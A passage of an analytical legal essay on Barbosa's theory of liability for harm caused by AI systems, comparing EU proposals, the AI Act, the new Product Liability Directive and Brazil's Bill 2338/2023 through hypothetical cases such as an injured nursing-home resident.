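The proposal was stricter on operators when a hacker was involved. If an outsider interfered with the system and could not be found or could not pay, the operator had to pay. The nursing home would then owe Mrs Alves compensation even if it had changed the robot's password every week. Under Barbosa's own test for fault liability, a home that careful would not be liable.

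Barbosa welcomed the proposal because it dropped the idea of making the machine itself liable and combined strict liability with compulsory insurance. She also liked that it allocated liability according to the risk of each kind of system, instead of making people pay simply because they had caused harm.

She criticises the Parliament for being imprecise about unlawfulness and saying almost nothing about causation. The list of damage probably illustrates the first problem. Besides death, injury and damage to property, it includes significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. The borrower who was refused a loan has certainly lost money, but it is unclear whether he must also show that the bank violated one of his rights. The one provision she could use on causation was Article 10, which reduced or excluded liability if the victim had contributed to the harm. A court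 could apply it by comparing spheres of risk.

### Why she still ranks fault higher

Although Barbosa supports strict liability for AI, she thinks fault liability is better in principle because it corresponds more fully to the idea of law. A careless driver who compensates a pedestrian is answering for having failed another person, whereas a strict liability statute can make an operator pay even if they were careful and failed nobody. She also considers the usual cap on compensation a drawback of strict liability.

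These views are compatible up to a point. However admirable its principle, fault liability gives victims nothing when nobody was careless, so a legislator can reasonably add strict liability in fields where this happens often. If somebody was at fault, the victim can still sue for whatever strict liability doesn't cover.

It is harder to defend ranking responsibility for risk below responsibility for carelessness. On Barbosa's theory, whoever takes on a risk answers for the harm that comes from it. If this is real responsibility, it is not obvious why it should rank lower. If it isn't, the operator pays mainly because somebody has to, which is close to the reasoning she rejected when others proposed electronic persons and funds that pay first. She would probably say that both kinds of responsibility are real, but that a careless person also made a bad choice in the particular case. That explains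 why carelessness deserves more blame, but it doesn't justify the ranking, because compensation is not a punishment.

The European Commission chose fault liability in 2022 because it wanted to respect the differences between national legal traditions and thought that the AI products most likely to justify strict liability were not yet widely available. Torres compared the Commission's proposal with the Parliament's, found that the Commission's changed the rules of proof only slightly, and considered the Parliament's approach fairer.

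### Using the AI Act against a careless company

A victim can win a fault-based claim only if the defendant breached a duty. Barbosa finds many such duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation, but she thinks national courts can base one on those duties.

If the nursing home's lifting robot is a high-risk system, its provider, the company that developed it and put it on the market, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data and make it accurate and secure enough. The robot must also record events automatically and allow people to supervise it. The home, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, have competent staff supervise the robot, and enter only relevant and representative data. A company that substantially modifies the robot legally becomes its provider, so the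 firm that supplied the update might take over the provider's duties. The original developer would then have to cooperate with that firm.

If the developer breached its duty to make the robot accurate, Barbosa would first ask whether that duty is meant to protect people like Mrs Alves. If it is, the breach is unlawful in the second sense of Article 483, as well as in the first, since the robot injured her body. The court could then presume that the developer was at fault, and the developer's role responsibility would become liability for all injuries that compliance could have prevented. A duty owed only to public authorities, such as cooperating with an inspection, would not have these effects.

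The refused borrower might gain more from this than Mrs Alves, because he may have lost only money and would then need a protective rule. Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses in the Act. Barbosa does not determine article by article which of the Act's provisions are protective rules, so a court would still have to do so.

She is more troubled by the Act's presumptions of conformity. A provider that follows certain official technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Barbosa leaves open how far victims can rebut this presumption. If they cannot, a developer might escape liability by following a standard that ignores frail people. A court could perhaps treat the presumption as a matter between the company and the market authorities, because it would be odd for the engineers who wrote a standard to determine what Mrs Alves is owed.

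She also recognises that the Act's transparency duties will do little against secrecy. They address cognitive opacity, but the Act protects trade secrets, and deep learning remains technically opaque. The duty to record events might help victims, but only if they can see the records.

Barbosa criticises the Act for relying on the Commission to decide which systems are high-risk. The Commission can add uses to the list or remove them, but it has to follow criteria such as how autonomous the system is, whether it has already caused harm and how easily people can reverse its results. If it removed a use, victims would lose the rules on which Barbosa wants to base their claims and would have to rely on the vaguer general duties of care in national law.

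At the moment they often have to do this anyway. DECO (2026), the Portuguese consumer association, explains that the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. More rules followed on 2 August 2026, but the EU has repeatedly postponed the safeguards for high-risk systems. DECO calls these postponements an intolerable risk for consumers. They also delay much of Barbosa's solution, because a developer cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. She might use the postponed rules as a description of what a careful company does, as she did with the guidelines for robo-advisers, but those guidelines spelled out duties already in force.

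### The presumption of causation

The Commission's 2022 proposal, the *Diretiva Responsabilidade da IA* (2022), or AI Liability Directive, was meant to help victims with the causal link. Under Article 4, a court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if three conditions were met:

1. The defendant was at fault because it breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant could prove this, or the court could presume it.
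2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that this fault influenced the output or the failure.
3. The claimant proved that the output or the failure gave rise to the damage.

Mrs Alves could meet the first condition against the developer, because it never tested the grip on frail people. She could also meet the third, since the grip is known to have broken her arm. The second is doubtful, because a court might not regard a one-in-three chance as reasonably likely. If it did, the developer would have to disprove the link.

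For high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act would satisfy the first condition. A provider's breach could concern training data quality, transparency, human supervision, accuracy and security, or a failure to correct a known problem. A user's breach could be ignoring the instructions or entering data irrelevant to the system's purpose. The relevance requirement might have protected the nursing home, because a resident's body weight is relevant to a lifting robot even if the number entered is wrong.

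The presumption would also not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would apply only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

Barbosa objects that it is unclear what the court presumes if the victim has already proved that the output caused the damage. This objection is not very strong, because the court presumes the earlier link, between the missing test and the grip, which Mrs Alves cannot prove. The second condition already requires some evidence of this link, but the victim would only have to show that it was reasonably likely, which is a real advantage.

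Her other, better objection is that the Commission confuses the first condition, which concerns the purpose of the duty, with the second, which concerns probability. Barbosa's own test omits the second condition, so Mrs Alves could win against all three companies under that test but lose against all three under Article 4. Barbosa also notes that the Commission had no solution for harm to which a third party or the victim contributed.

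However, the second condition is useful when a developer's lapse is unlikely to have caused the harm. If there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the missing test had affected the grip, the Commission's rule would protect the developer, but Barbosa's would make it prove that it wasn't responsible.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Barbosa's objections to Article 4 therefore concern a rule that will not become law. Victims also lost a proposed rule she had not criticised, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. National law still governs claims based on fault, and a Portuguese court persuaded by her theory could apply it without new EU legislation.

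### Harm that nobody could control

Barbosa mainly criticizes the EU because it had no strict liability for harm caused by an AI system that nobody could control. Her example is an algorithm that corrupts its own data and then injures someone, even though every company involved may have complied with the AI Act. She thinks the European rules are based on the assumption that people can control the risks of autonomous systems, when it is already clear in practice that they often can't, and will become clearer as the technology develops.

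Three days after a Brazilian journal accepted her article, the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, *Diretiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024), which partly answers this criticism. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it was put on the market. This makes it harder for manufacturers to excuse unpredictable behaviour as normal for a machine that learns. As Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise later, while the product is still under their control, for example because they did not provide a security update.

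Under the directive, Mrs Alves could probably win a claim against the robot's manufacturer. A court may presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, and a lifting robot that breaks a resident's arm while lifting her has obviously malfunctioned. She would not have to find out whose mistake caused the malfunction. If she needed evidence, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose it.

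Two other presumptions are close to Barbosa's thinking. A court presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of the damage the victim suffered. It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. In both cases, the court considers the kind of harm the rule or defect concerns before it asks what happened inside the machine.

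But the directive also contains the mixture she disliked in Article 4 of the withdrawn proposal. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim can still obtain a presumption by showing that a defect or a causal link is likely. Her objection to probability therefore also applies to existing EU law.

The directive also does not impose the strict liability on operators that Barbosa wants. It applies to manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, so it does not make the nursing home liable as the robot's user. Like the 1989 decree-law, it does not cover the pure economic loss of the teacher and the restaurant owner. Even a victim with a broken arm gets nothing under the directive if there was no defect. Portugal may still pass the statute on operators that she wants, because the directive allows national liability on grounds other than a defect, according to Reed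 Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

She argues that makers of software that learns without supervision should not escape liability by pointing to the limits of science. The directive lets member states make exceptions to this defence for specific kinds of products under certain conditions, so the Portuguese parliament could also try to write her interpretation into law. Finland's draft leaves the defence out entirely.

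Member states must adapt their laws by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith surveyed them in August and found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, but it knew of no public progress in Portugal. If Portugal misses the deadline, Mrs Alves cannot simply rely on the directive against a private manufacturer, because directives bind states. A court would have to interpret the 1989 decree-law in line with the directive as far as the decree-law's wording allows, and she might have a claim against the Portuguese state. The new rules apply only to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so the old rules would still cover an older robot even if Portugal meets the deadline.

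### Brazil's Article 27

A Brazilian bill contained the strict liability that Barbosa found lacking in Europe. She had worked with Brazilian lawyers for years. In 2021 she edited *Direito Digital e Inteligência Artificial: Diálogos entre Brasil e Europa* with Filipe Braga Netto, Michael César Silva and José Luiz de Moura Faleiros Júnior. A chapter by Mariana Marques Rielli criticises the idea that transparency can fix the opacity of algorithms, and Barbosa draws on it for her three kinds of opacity. Her 2024 article grew out of an invitation to speak about the European debate at a conference that a law and technology group at the University of São Paulo held on 23 May 2024.

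Like the AI Act, Bill 2338/2023 classifies systems by risk. Its original high-risk list included credit scoring, medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles that could endanger people. Article 27 made the supplier or operator of a high-risk system strictly liable for financial and moral harm. For lower-risk systems, it presumed fault and placed the burden of proof on the defendant. The supplier or operator could escape liability by proving either that it had not marketed, used or profited from the system, or that the harm was due entirely to the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control.

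This is close to the Parliament's 2020 proposal, and Barbosa praises it for similar reasons. The refused borrower would not have to show that the bank had been careless, only that its scoring system had caused his loss. She does not repeat her criticism about classification, although the competent Brazilian authority could also change the list of high-risk systems. That criticism is stronger here, because the list would determine whether the victim's claim depends on fault.

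Barbosa objects that Article 27 made the supplier or operator of a high-risk system strictly liable only to the extent of its participation in the damage. She argues that a company may be responsible for a risk without having helped cause the damage. Even if several companies did contribute, nobody may be able to tell how much each contributed. In Mrs Alves's case, a court would not know whether the developer, the update company or the home caused the injury, so it would have to invent their shares or dismiss the claim.

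Barbosa reads the limit as reducing what each company owes the victim. Its placement in the sentence that creates strict liability supports this reading. But the article began by requiring the supplier or operator to repair the damage in full, so perhaps the shares mattered only when the defendants settled accounts among themselves. Barbosa would have no reason to object to that, since her own solution allows it too.

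The Senate removed this rule when it passed a new version of the bill in December 2024. The revised bill largely leaves liability for AI to Brazil's consumer code and Civil Code. Both codes already contain forms of strict liability, and the consumer code makes multiple wrongdoers jointly liable, so a consumer might be better off than under Article 27 as Barbosa read it. But the bill no longer contains the special rule for AI that she had held up as an example to Europe.

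The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president said the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. The deputies could still restore strict liability for high-risk systems, and would then have to decide again whether each company owes the victim full damages or only a share.
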